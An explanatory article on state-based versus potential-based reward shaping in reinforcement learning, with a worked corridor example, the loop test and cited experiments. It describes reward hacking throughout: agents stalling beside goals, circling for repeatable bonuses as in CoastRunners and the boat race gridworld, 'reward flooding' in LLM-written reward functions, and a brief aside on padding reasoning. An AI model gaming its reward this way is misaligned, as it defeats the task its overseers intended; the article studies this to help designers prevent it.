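# Delta-based and state-based reward shaping in reinforcement learning

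## What it means to reward a state or a change of state

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment (such as a board game, a simulated robot's world or a conversation) and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward, so what it learns depends heavily on what is rewarded.

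Suppose a designer wants to guide an agent towards a goal and can score every state by how promising it looks. A state-based reward gives the agent that score at every step. A delta-based reward, named after the Greek letter used for a difference in mathematics, gives it the change in score from one step to the next. Both give more reward for a step towards the goal than for a step away from it. They differ when the agent stands still or doubles back. It then keeps collecting the state-based reward but not the delta-based one, provided the delta-based reward is negative when the score falls.

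### States, actions and returns

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the standard account of the setting. At each time step, the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and a reward and a new state s′ follow. The step from s to s′ by way of a is called a transition. A state, in this technical sense, includes everything about the present moment that affects what can happen next, so also knowing the earlier history would not improve a prediction. For example, if a door opens only for an agent that picked up a key some time ago, then having the key is part of the state.

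A policy, π, is a rule for acting: for each state it gives the probability of each action. Many tasks break into episodes, such as plays of a game, and an episode ends on arrival in a terminal state or when time runs out. Training tries to raise the return, G, which is the total reward from some step onward:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 1, every reward counts in full. At γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps later counts for about 37 percent of its full value, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 100. An optimal policy is one with the highest possible expected return.

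In one of Sutton and Barto's exercises, a robot in a maze earns a reward of +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and after a while it stops getting better at escaping. Every escape earns the same total reward however long it takes, so the return doesn't favour quicker routes. A discount factor below 1 would fix this, as would a reward of −1 for every step spent in the maze.

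### Why designers add reward

The reward that defines the task, R, is often sparse. In a maze, the agent receives it only at the exit, and in chess, only at the end of the game. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, and until it happens to reach the maze's exit, it receives zero reward for every action.

Delayed rewards remain a problem even after the first success. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the later a reward comes after an action, the more decisions separate the two, so the reward is weaker evidence about that action. The number of reachable states grows exponentially with the delay. They define the "reward horizon" as the number of decisions an agent must make before it gets accurate feedback, and they treat added reward as a way to shorten it.

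Wiewiora (2003) notes in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, in the worst case, a learner whose initial value estimates are below the true ones may need time exponential in the size of the state and action space to first reach a goal. The problem also appears in small, ordinary tasks. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents on a nine-by-nine grid crossed by a line of lava with a single gap, where the only reward was for reaching the far corner. After three million steps, agents with no extra reward still ran out of time in 22 percent of episodes, and in 88 percent of those timeouts they had not crossed the line. Fewer than 2 percent of episodes ended in the lava, so the agents had learned to survive but not to find the gap reliably.

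The usual remedy is reward shaping, in which the designer adds a second term, F, to the reward R and trains the agent on R + F. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) states explicitly that R alone remains the measure of how well the agent does. F serves only to help the agent learn. Discarding R and training on a learned substitute is not reward shaping, and the mathematical guarantees for shaping do not apply to it without further argument.

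Sutton and Barto are wary of putting this kind of help into the reward. They think a reward should specify what the agent is to achieve, not how. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find a way to capture them but still lose the game. They would instead put prior knowledge into the agent's starting policy or value estimates. The two approaches can be equivalent. Wiewiora proved that one form of shaping, the discounted difference described below, has the same effect on Q-learning (a common algorithm that learns a value for each action in each state) as changing the starting value estimates.

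The shaping discussed here starts from a potential, Φ (phi), a function that gives every state a score. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) calls it a "heuristic of goodness". In tasks with a single goal, it usually measures closeness to that goal. Wiewiora likens the potential to a topography over the states, and a helpful potential puts the goal on high ground.

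The designer has to make up the score, which takes some skill. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, uses a grid world in which each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes the intended way with probability 0.8, otherwise in a random direction. An agent heading for the goal makes roughly 0.8 cells of progress per step, so it should need about the remaining distance divided by 0.8 steps to get there. The potential is minus that number. On a map with walls, the designer must also choose how to measure distance. Straight-line distance is easy to compute but can steer the agent into a wall. The length of the shortest open path avoids this, but the designer needs the map to calculate it.

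### A corridor for comparing payments

A small example makes the differences between payments easy to check by hand. A corridor has six cells in a row, with the numbers 0 to 5. The agent starts in cell 0. At each step it can go left, go right or stay, and going left in cell 0 leaves it in cell 0. Arrival in cell 5 ends the episode and pays 10, which is the whole of the task reward. An episode lasts at most 100 steps. The potential is the cell number, so Φ runs from 0 at the start to 5 at the goal. Where no discount factor appears, γ = 1. (Strictly speaking, the number of steps left is also part of the state, since it affects what can happen next. Φ ignores it.)

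As in the maze exercise, the task reward does not depend on speed. A walk earns 10 whether it reaches cell 5 on the fifth step or the ninety-ninth.

An agent acting at random would usually solve a corridor this short. If it picks among the three actions with equal probability and nothing cuts the episode off, it needs 45 steps on average to reach cell 5. With the goal in cell N, the average is 3N(N + 1)/2, which grows roughly with the square of the length. For a goal in cell 50, the average is 3,825 steps, far beyond a limit of 100, so a designer would want to use shaping.

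### Four ways to pay

The table lists four candidates for F and the reward each gives for a single step in the corridor. The event bonus gives b = 1 for entering cell 3 from another cell.

| Payment | Formula | From cell 2 to cell 3 | Staying in cell 3 | From cell 3 to cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state's score | Φ(s′) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Fixed bonus for an event | b if the event occurs, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
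| One-sided difference | max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s)) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Signed difference | Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The simplest scheme is to reward the agent with the state's score, and for some tasks it is the right one. Sutton and Barto describe a cart that must keep a pole upright, with a reward of +1 for every step on which the pole has not fallen. Staying in a good state is the whole task there, so rewarding it does no harm. In the corridor, the task is to reach a destination, and a high score along the way only indicates progress.

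An event bonus suits tasks with recognisable stages. In the lecture slides *Reward Engineering*, Hahsler gives the examples of picking up a key and opening a door, and rewards each milestone only the first time the agent reaches it. The state must then record which milestones the agent has reached; otherwise the same transition from s to s′ would sometimes earn the bonus and sometimes not. With that record, and if the agent cannot lose a milestone, a one-time bonus is itself a signed difference in a score equal to b times the number of milestones reached so far. A bonus given on every occurrence, like the one in the table, cannot be written as a difference in this way.

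The one-sided difference rewards a rise in the score and gives zero for a fall. It is appealing because it encourages progress without penalizing the agent. Khabibullaev and Dandekar included it in their experiments as the "naive" bonus, a control for comparison with proper shaping. In the table, it differs from the signed difference only in the step back from cell 3 to cell 2.

The signed difference charges for that step exactly what the step forward paid. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides present, gave it the form that allows for discounting, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and proved that under certain conditions adding it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. This version goes by the name of potential-based shaping. Khabibullaev and Dandekar split it into two parts:

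γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′)

The bracketed term is the change in potential from the old state to the new one. The remaining term is zero when γ = 1 and −0.01 times the new state's potential when γ = 0.99. With γ = 0.99, an agent that stays in cell 3, where the potential is 3, therefore receives −0.03 instead of zero. If the potential is negative, such as minus the distance to the goal, the agent receives a small bonus for standing still.

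Two other ideas have names that are easily confused with delta-based shaping. The temporal-difference error, written as a lower-case delta (δ), is the gap between a learner's current value estimate and the updated estimate it forms after one more step, so it is part of the learning algorithm and arises whatever the reward is based on. "Difference rewards", a method for teams of agents, gives each agent the team's result minus the result the team would have had without that agent's contribution. *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, by Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, treats this method as distinct from potential-based shaping.

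### Neutral moves and reward hacking

A neutral move is an action, or a loop of actions, that leaves the score unchanged. Examples in the corridor are staying put, pushing left in cell 0, and stepping right and then left. A neutral move may still change the state. In the lava grid, the agent has to turn before it can move in a new direction, and turning changes its heading but not its distance to the goal. Some neutral moves are therefore necessary, and a scheme that punished all of them heavily would be a poor one. A neutral move that earns reward is dangerous because the agent can repeat it until time runs out.

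An agent is reward hacking when it earns high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes cases in which agents completed the task as the researchers had defined it but not as they had intended it. It also reports that experienced developers have learned to expect exploitable loopholes in most reward functions, and to keep distrusting a new one even after extensive testing.

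Skalse and colleagues (2022) offered a sharper criterion, which appears in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026). Under this criterion, the proxy reward on which an agent trains is hackable if, for some pair of policies, the one with the higher return under the proxy has the lower return under the true reward.

For a shaped task, R is the true reward and R + F is the proxy. Suppose one policy walks straight to cell 5, and another walks to cell 4 and then paces between cells 3 and 4 until the hundredth step. Under R, the first policy earns 10 and the second earns nothing. If the second earns more than the first under R + F, the shaping is hackable. Whether that happens depends on which of the four shaping rewards the designer chose for F.

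## How agents collect reward by stalling or going in circles

If the corridor agent receives the state's score on top of the task reward, it collects far more by pacing than by walking to the goal. An agent that walks straight to cell 5 collects 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 on the way and 10 for arriving, or 25 in all. An agent that walks to cell 4 and then paces between cells 3 and 4 has 346 by the hundredth step and never reaches the goal. An agent that stands still in cell 4 collects even more, because it has 10 when it gets there on its fourth step and gains 4 on each of the remaining 96 steps, for a total of 394.

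### Waiting next to the goal

| Policy, with the state's score as F | Task reward | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to cell 5 | 10 | 25 |
| Walk to cell 4, then pace between cells 3 and 4 | 0 | 346 |
| Walk to cell 4 and wait there | 0 | 394 |
| Wait in cell 4 and enter cell 5 on step 100 | 10 | 405 |

Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent stops collecting reward. From cell 4, finishing yields 15, which is the score of cell 5 plus the task reward. Waiting for four steps yields 16, so the agent gets less reward by finishing unless time has almost run out.

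The best policy in the table finishes on the last possible step. The task reward in the corridor doesn't depend on speed, so this policy earns as much of it as the direct walk. But the policy only works if the agent knows how many steps remain. An agent that observes only its cell can't time its exit, and the best it can do is stay in cell 4 permanently.

A designer might try to fix this by raising the goal reward from 10. It would have to exceed 379 for the direct walk to beat waiting, or 3,979 with a limit of 1,000 steps. Shrinking the scores has the same effect. They would have to fall to less than 2.7 percent of their size, so that cell 4 gave about a tenth of a point per step, and a longer time limit would require even smaller scores.

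An agent can collect more reward by stalling even when every cell has the same score. If every cell gave a reward of 1, an agent that walked directly to the goal would collect 15, while one that never reached it would collect 100. A constant reward is harmless in a task that never ends, because every policy collects it equally. It distorts behaviour when the agent's choices affect how long the episode lasts.

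With discounting, there is a simple test. A payment of c per step, collected for ever, is worth c/(1 − γ). An agent one step away from a goal worth G therefore prefers to stall when

c/(1 − γ) > G, or equivalently c > (1 − γ)G.

At γ = 0.99, a reward of 0.2 per step, collected indefinitely, has a discounted value of 20, twice that of a goal worth 10. Stalling is worth more than the goal whenever it yields over 0.1 per step. A time limit lowers the value of stalling, but often not by enough. Over 100 steps, 0.2 per step still comes to 12.7 after discounting. The threshold falls as γ rises, and at γ = 0.999 without a time limit, it is only 0.01 per step.

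*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports stalling of this kind in agents that learned by imitation. A second network scored how closely each move resembled an expert's, and a formula converted the score into a reward. When the formula always gave positive rewards, the agents failed to learn the task in any of the grid environments, and their episodes always ran to the time limit.

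### Negative scores and early exits

A designer who has seen an agent stall might switch to negative scores, such as minus the distance to the goal. In the corridor, Φ then runs from −5 in cell 0 to 0 in cell 5, so each extra step before the goal lowers the agent's total reward. The direct walk earns −4 − 3 − 2 − 1 − 0 + 10 = 0, while waiting in cell 4 until time runs out earns −106.

Hurrying helps only if the goal is the quickest way out. Suppose there is a pit just to the left of cell 0, and falling into it ends the episode with no task reward. The pit is six cells from the goal, so the fall itself scores −6. The direct walk, at 0, is still better. Now move the goal to cell 10 and leave everything else alone. The walk costs 45 on the way and earns 10 at the end, for a total of −35. The pit is now 11 cells from the goal, and jumping into it at once scores −11. The agent's best policy is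 to fail as quickly as possible. (The switch happens with the goal in cell 7, where walking earns −11 and jumping −8.)

The pit is a danger even in the short corridor, where walking is the better policy, because an untrained agent doesn't know how to walk straight. An agent that avoids the pit but otherwise moves at random, with no time limit, averages −150 by the time it reaches cell 5. The pit's −6 is much better, so training may settle on the pit before the agent has ever walked directly to cell 5.

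*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) found a local optimum of this sort with a simulated inverted pendulum. When each step carries a penalty and leaving the permitted region ends the episode, quitting early can be a good strategy. The paper suggests either a penalty for termination or an "alive bonus" for every step that doesn't end the episode. Both need tuning. In the ten-cell corridor, the penalty for the pit would have to exceed 24. If an alive bonus outweighs the per-step penalties, the agent again collects reward by waiting next to the goal.

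Either bias can go unnoticed if the test task happens to reward it. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for algorithms that learn rewards or imitate experts, includes two environments that expose the problem. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in the first environment, so the agent should keep alternating, and −1 in the second, so it should end the episode at once. An algorithm that always assigns negative rewards will score well in the second environment and badly in the first.

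The imitation experiments had the same limitation. Agents trained with rewards that were always negative did well in Empty and DoorKey, two grid tasks that end early only when the agent succeeds. In GoToDoor, which an agent can also end without succeeding, they had shorter episodes and a lower success rate than agents trained with rewards that could take either sign.

### Bonuses that can be earned again

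An agent can also collect reward repeatedly from an event if it can make the event happen again. In the corridor, suppose the agent gets a bonus of 1 each time it enters cell 3 from another cell. Walking directly to the goal earns the bonus once, for a total of 11. An agent that paces between cells 3 and 4 enters cell 3 on steps 3, 5, 7 and so on up to 99, which is 49 times, for a total of 49. Pacing earns more than walking to the goal whenever the bonus is larger than 1/48 of the goal reward, or about 0.21 here. Agents can exploit rewards based on changes in score in the same way when those rewards leave out part of the difference, as researchers found with a simulated bicycle and an image-navigation agent.

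The best-known case of a repeatable bonus comes from CoastRunners, a motorboat racing video game. OpenAI trained agents on it in 2016 using Universe, its software for running agents on games. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the researchers assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

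The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them again just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but it still scored higher than is possible by completing the course normally. On average, it scored 20 percent higher than human players.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind later described the points as a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track (*Specification gaming*, 2020). Shaping rewards can change the optimal policy if they are not potential-based, and this one changed it from racing to going in circles.

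The two accounts differ in a way that affects the fix. In OpenAI's, the points were the game's own score, which the researchers used to represent the whole task. Replacing that score with a signed difference would have removed the incentive to circle, but someone would still have had to add the missing reward for finishing. OpenAI instead proposed having the agent imitate human players, collecting human feedback on its episodes, or inferring a "common sense" reward from many similar games.

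### The boat race gridworld

A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) reduced CoastRunners to a boat race on a ring of eight cells around a wall. The middle cell of each side has an arrow that points clockwise. The boat gets a reward of 3 each time it enters an arrow cell in the direction of the arrow, and a penalty of 1 on every step. An episode lasts 100 steps. A separate performance score, which the agent never observes, is the number of clockwise steps minus the number of counter-clockwise ones.

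A boat that drives laps enters an arrow cell on every second step, so it earns 50 × 3 − 100 = 50 and has a hidden score of 100. A boat that repeatedly steps onto the first arrow and backs off enters an arrow cell just as often, so it also earns 50, but its hidden score is 0. The rewards match step by step (2, −1, 2, −1 and so on), so the two policies also have equal returns under discounting. According to a comment in the published code, DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds*, other solutions "get the same reward".

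The boat race is a milder case than CoastRunners, where circling earned more reward than racing. In the gridworld, going back and forth earns 50, the same as driving laps perfectly. A boat that completes twelve laps but wastes four steps bumping into walls earns only 44. Because going back and forth beats this slightly clumsy driving, the reward is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' criterion.

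Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each, using 20 random seeds and dropping the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms earned high reward and learned to "dither" instead of completing the race. Going back and forth earns the same reward as doing laps, so they probably learned it because it is easier to learn, since it involves two cells and a lap involves eight. Leike and colleagues also note that one way to understand the problem is that the reward is not potential-based.

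In a later experiment, reported in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) trained ten agents directly on the hidden lap score, and all ten drove laps. They then changed each network's weights in small steps, looking for behaviour as different as possible while holding the visible reward roughly constant. The three agents whose behaviour changed most ended up stepping on and off a single arrow, with zero net progress. Starting with agents that drove laps did not prevent this, because the visible reward did not favour laps over stepping on and off an arrow.

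Language models seem to settle the tie differently. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash a description of the boat race and had them plan whole sequences of moves. With a fixed, generic prompt, both drove clockwise, earning a visible reward of 10 and a hidden score of 20. Gallego then let the models revise their own instructions based only on the visible reward. The revisions made the models worse by both measures, and Claude's median result fell to −5 visible and −10 hidden. Gallego calls this reward hacking, but it differs from the CoastRunners loophole because the visible reward fell too.

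### Reward flooding

Language models can now write these rewards, and they make the same mistake. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write shaping rewards as short Python functions, then trained agents with them. Most of their tasks came from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In one MiniGrid task, DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

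Without shaping, agents succeeded in 2.3 percent of DoorKey-8×8 episodes. With shaping functions that were each written by the model in a single attempt, they succeeded in 58.3 percent on average. The standard deviation was 47 points, so most functions either worked well or hardly worked at all.

A common fault was what Wang and colleagues call reward flooding, in which the rewards given at every step outweigh the reward for finishing the task. One reward function gave 0.02 for each forward step. The agent collected a lot of reward by walking in circles and solved the task about 5 percent of the time.

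A reward of 0.02 per forward step can add up to more than the reward for solving the task. *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) gives the task reward in DoorKey-8×8 as 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken)/640, with a limit of 640 steps, so an agent that solves the task directly in 18 steps receives 0.97. It would collect slightly more than that from 49 forward steps. An agent that alternates forward steps with turns until the limit takes 320 forward steps and collects 6.4.

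Discounting narrows the gap. At γ = 0.99, the value Wang and colleagues used, circling like this for ever is worth about 1, and wider circles with fewer turns are worth up to 2. The goal reward is worth 0.82 if it arrives on the eighteenth step, and the agent picks up a few forward bonuses on the way there. The two options are closer than the undiscounted totals suggest, but a beginner gets paid for moving forward in its very first episode and almost never sees the goal. (A language model paid for each step of its reasoning can run up reward in a similar way, by padding.)

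Another reward function combined sound bonuses with an unsound one. It gave one-time bonuses of 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door, plus 0.01 for each step spent holding the key. The holding bonus is state-based, and an agent that holds the key forever collects a discounted total of 1 at γ = 0.99, slightly more than the goal reward. In a short trial run, the agent succeeded 29 percent of the time. The model then removed the holding bonus and added a bonus for progress across the grid, and success rose to 67 percent. After further revisions, the final function reached 99 percent in full training. Because the model changed several things at once, these figures don't show how much of the gain came from removing the holding bonus.

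### A warning sign and its false alarms

Wang and colleagues used a simple rule to catch flooding. After a trial run, usually of 500 episodes, their program raised a flag if the mean shaped reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20 percent. The language model then received its old code with a warning about reward hacking, and wrote a new version. They call the rule a heuristic, not proof of hacking.

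The rule's weakness is that an agent halfway through learning a task can look the same as one that is farming bonuses. During revisions of the key-holding function, the bonuses for the key and the door rose to 0.5 each. An agent that had learned to earn both bonuses, but not yet to reach the goal, would collect about 1 per episode with no successes. The rule would flag it even though it was making the progress the designer wanted.

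To test whether such false alarms did harm, Wang and colleagues turned the rule off. The success rate rose from 71 to 100 percent in KeyCorridor, another MiniGrid task, but only from 93 to 95 percent in DoorKey-8×8. They concluded that the rule was raising false alarms and prompting needless rewrites, though they kept it for extreme cases and as a modest safeguard in a third task, UnlockPickup. Their results give little support for that safeguard, since the success rate in UnlockPickup was 25 percent without the rule and 21 percent with it.

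The KeyCorridor result is weak evidence too. It rests on three random seeds, and other runs of the full system on the same task averaged from 35 to 87 percent success. If false alarms were the main problem, making the rule harder to trigger should also have helped. When Wang and colleagues raised the reward threshold from 0.5 to 1.0, success in KeyCorridor fell from 53 to 48 percent, and when they lowered it to 0.3, success rose to 74 percent. With five seeds at most and standard deviations of 40 points or more, none of these differences means much.

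The alarms in simulated running and hopping were clearly false. Those tasks reward forward speed at every step and have no finish line, so the program recorded a success rate of zero for every agent, however well it moved. Mean rewards were around 2,000. The program flagged every trial run, and the language model responded by removing useful terms from its reward function. Wang and colleagues replaced the rule in these tasks with a check on whether the return was falling or had stopped improving. That ended the false alarms, but the agents did not clearly improve. The average return went from 2,040 to 2,215 for the runner and from 525 to 472 for the hopper, and both changes were well within the spread between runs.

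Much of the benefit may come from advice that needs no detector. In one comparison, the language model received the trial results and a fixed list of common mistakes to avoid, such as adding per-step bonuses, but no warning about its own function. Agents then succeeded 87.6 percent of the time in DoorKey-8×8, compared with 97.6 percent under the full system and 68.6 percent when the model received only the trial results. The corresponding rates in KeyCorridor were 70.7, 86.7 and 11.5 percent.

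Wang and colleagues also put the advice in the first prompt, along with a complete description of the programming interface. The models' first reward functions for DoorKey-8×8 then led to success rates of 79 percent with Claude Haiku 4.5, 91 percent with Claude Opus 5 and 99.5 percent with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

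## Why signed differences pay nothing for a round trip

Suppose the corridor agent's reward at each step is the change in its cell number instead of the cell number itself. Stepping from cell 3 to cell 4 gives a reward of 1 and stepping back gives −1, so the agent gains nothing by pacing between the two cells until time runs out.

The same cancelling happens on any path. Say an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. Without discounting, the signed differences add up to

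[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

When the signed differences are added up, every score between the first and the last appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives in that state and a minus sign when it leaves. These terms cancel, which is called telescoping, and only the last score minus the first remains. Height on a hill works the same way. On any walk, the total climb minus the total descent is the height of the finish minus the height of the start, so the result is zero if the walk ends where it began.

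The sum doesn't depend on why the agent moved. If moves sometimes go wrong at random, the sum still telescopes in every episode, and therefore on average.

### The corridor with signed differences

The table compares the total reward under state-based and delta-based shaping for the policies used earlier to show the problem with rewarding the state's score. Both totals include the task reward of 10 for reaching cell 5.

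| Policy | Total with the state's score | Total with the signed difference |
|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to cell 5 | 25 | 15 |
| Walk to cell 4, then pace between cells 3 and 4 | 346 | 4 |
| Walk to cell 4 and wait there | 394 | 4 |
| Wait in cell 4 and enter cell 5 on step 100 | 405 | 15 |

Any episode that reaches the goal receives 5 in total from the differences, plus 10 for arriving. Any other episode receives a total equal to the number of the cell where it ends, which is at most 4. Finishing is therefore better than waiting until time runs out, even if the goal reward is zero, and a longer time limit doesn't change this.

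The direct walk and the last-minute finish still tie, because the signed difference adds the same 5 to both.

An agent that fails in cell 4 receives a shaping reward of 4, while one that fails in cell 0 receives none, although both get the same task reward. This does no harm in the corridor, because an agent that succeeds receives more than either. In other tasks, the shaping reward left over at the end of an episode can change which policy is optimal, so the invariance theorem needs a condition to prevent this.

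Signed differences also remove the incentive to quit early. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the differences, so scores from −5 to 0 produce the same rewards as scores from 0 to 5. In the ten-cell corridor with a pit beside the start, the state-based negative scores gave −35 for walking to the goal and −11 for jumping into the pit. With signed differences, walking gives 20 and jumping gives −1. Wandering no longer reduces the agent's total either. In the five-cell version, a random walk that avoided the pit averaged −150 before reaching the goal with state-based scores. With signed differences, it gets 15, the same as the direct walk.

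### The loop test

A signed difference adds up to zero around every loop because the sum telescopes. Conversely, any transition reward that adds up to zero around every loop is the signed difference of some potential. A designer can therefore check whether a reward is a signed difference by summing it around loops, without having a potential in mind.

In the lecture slides *Shaping*, Parr (2024) gives the condition for shaping rewards without discounting. The values of F must sum to zero over any sequence of transitions that leads from a state s₁ back to s₁. In one example of failure from the slides, a soccer robot gets extra reward for reaching the ball. The robot "vibrates", touching the ball over and over, and never tries to score. Touching the ball, letting it go and touching it again is a loop with a positive sum. Subtracting as much reward when the robot loses the ball as was added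 when it reached the ball would bring the sum to zero.

The shortest loop is staying in the same cell. The state's score fails on this loop because an agent that stays in cell 4 receives 4. The bonus of 1 for entering cell 3 gives nothing for staying put, but it fails on the trip from cell 3 to cell 4 and back, which earns 1. The one-sided difference also fails on that trip.

If a reward sums to zero over every round trip, the potential is easy to recover. Any state can serve as the reference, with a score of 0, and every other state's score is the sum of the rewards along a path from the reference. In the corridor, where a step right earns a reward of 1, the scores run from 0 to 5 if cell 0 is the reference and from −5 to 0 if cell 5 is. The two sets of scores differ by a constant, so the differences between states are the same in both.

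The choice of path doesn't matter. If two paths lead from the reference state to s, an agent could go out along one and come back along the other. That is a loop, so its sum is zero and the two paths must have the same total. One more step, from s to s′, turns a path to s into a path to s′, so

Φ(s′) = Φ(s) + F(s, s′),

which makes F the signed difference of Φ. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, prove a discounted version in much the same way, building the potential outward along shortest paths from a reference state.

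Three states are enough to see the test fail. Suppose the agent can go from A to B for a reward of 2, from B to C for 3, and from C back to A at a cost of 5. With A at 0, B must score 2 and C must score 5, and the step from C to A then costs 5, as it should. Now lower that cost to 4. B and C still have to score 2 and 5, but those scores imply a cost of 5 for the last step. No other choice of scores helps, because for any three numbers

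[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0,

while the three rewards add up to 1. The agent gains 1 per lap, or 33 in 99 steps.

Traders call this kind of loop arbitrage. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) describes a market in which people exchange goods directly at a fixed rate for each pair. If every pair of goods is exchangeable, the goods have consistent prices exactly when nobody can profit by trading one good for a second, the second for a third, and the third for the first. Exchange rates multiply where rewards add, so the logarithms of the rates correspond to rewards.

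The test applies to F alone, since the task reward may legitimately sum to something other than zero around a loop. Klassen's slides show a bicycle on a line of four positions leading to a goal, with a reward of −1 for each step along the line and 100 for reaching the goal. If each step towards the goal earns an extra 3 and steps away carry no penalty, a step forward and back earns 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent can earn more by riding back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. Klassen then gives the positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still earns 2, but a step back now earns −4, so the round trip totals −2, the same as without shaping.

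### One-way steps and long loops

A shaping reward can fail to be a difference in potential even when the agent has no loop to exploit. Suppose two one-way gates lead from a yard into the same room, with a shaping reward of 1 for the left gate and 3 for the right. The agent can't make a round trip because it can't leave the room. But no potential fits these rewards, because the room's potential would have to be both 1 and 3 higher than the yard's. If the right gate gives 1 less task reward than the left, the agent should go left, but the shaping reward makes it go right.

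To catch such cases, the loop test has to include loops that run backwards through one-way steps, with the reward for a backward step counted negatively. Going in by the right gate and backing out through the left gives 3 − 1 = 2. Jenner and colleagues compare routes instead: two routes with the same start, the same end and the same number of steps must have equal totals. (They need the number of steps to match because of discounting.)

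Checking only short loops can miss inconsistencies in longer ones. Jiang and colleagues give an example with six items in which the comparisons are consistent around every triangle but not around the full ring of six. Checking the triangles is enough if every pair of items is compared, but most environments don't provide a comparison for every pair of states, because an agent can usually reach only a few neighbouring states in one step.

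The boat race gridworld has a ring of eight cells. In its hidden performance score, moving one cell and then back adds up to zero, but a full clockwise lap adds up to 8. No potential that depends only on the boat's position can produce that score.

Here the failure is desirable because the task is to drive laps. A signed difference based on position would give no net reward for a lap. To reward laps with a signed difference, the designer would have to add a lap counter to the state, so that a boat back at the starting line is no longer in its starting state. The record of milestones that turns a one-time bonus into a signed difference works the same way.

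Signed differences can still reward a round trip if they are taken from a running total. In CoastRunners, each circuit of the lagoon returned the boat to the same place with more points, so the change in points was positive every time. For circling to earn no net reward, the difference must be in a quantity that a circuit leaves unchanged, such as the boat's progress along the course.

### When the difference is the whole reward

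So far the signed difference has been added to a task reward, but in many systems it is the entire reward. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), a platform for testing agents on Atari 2600 games, typically defines the reward as the change in score between consecutive frames. If a game starts at zero points, those changes add up to the final score. Without discounting, the agent's objective is therefore to maximize that score, regardless of when it earns points or how many it loses along the way.

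Rewarding the agent with the displayed score at every frame would change the task. The games run at 60 frames per second in real time, so a point scored one minute before the end would count 3,600 times, and a point scored ten minutes before the end would count 36,000 times. An agent with a decent score would also benefit from prolonging the game.

Signed differences also work for optimization problems. In *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent edits persistence diagrams, which summarize the shape of a data set, to minimize an objective J. The agent can receive −J once, at the end. If J can be evaluated after each edit, the reward can instead be J before the edit minus J after it. These rewards add up to the starting value of J minus the final one. Since the starting value is fixed, both options rank every sequence of edits in the same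 order, but with the second the agent learns much sooner which edits helped. The paper notes that with discounting, the sum no longer telescopes exactly.

An agent rewarded for signed differences can make up for a temporary loss. Suppose one sequence of edits takes J from 10 up to 14 and then down to 3, while another takes it from 10 to 6 and then to 4. The improvements in the first sequence are −4 and 11, which total 7, and those in the second are 4 and 2, which total 6. The first sequence gets the higher total, which is correct if only the final diagram matters. A state-based reward of −J after each edit gives totals of −17 and −10, which reverses the order.

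### Keeping a pole up and a room warm

In other tasks, what happens along the way is what matters. The standard example is balancing a pole on a cart. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, a widely used version of this task, offers both kinds of reward. By default, the agent receives 1 for every step, including the one on which it fails, up to a limit of 500 steps. The agent fails if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart leaves the track. With the alternative setting, it receives −1 for the step on which it fails and 0 for every other step.

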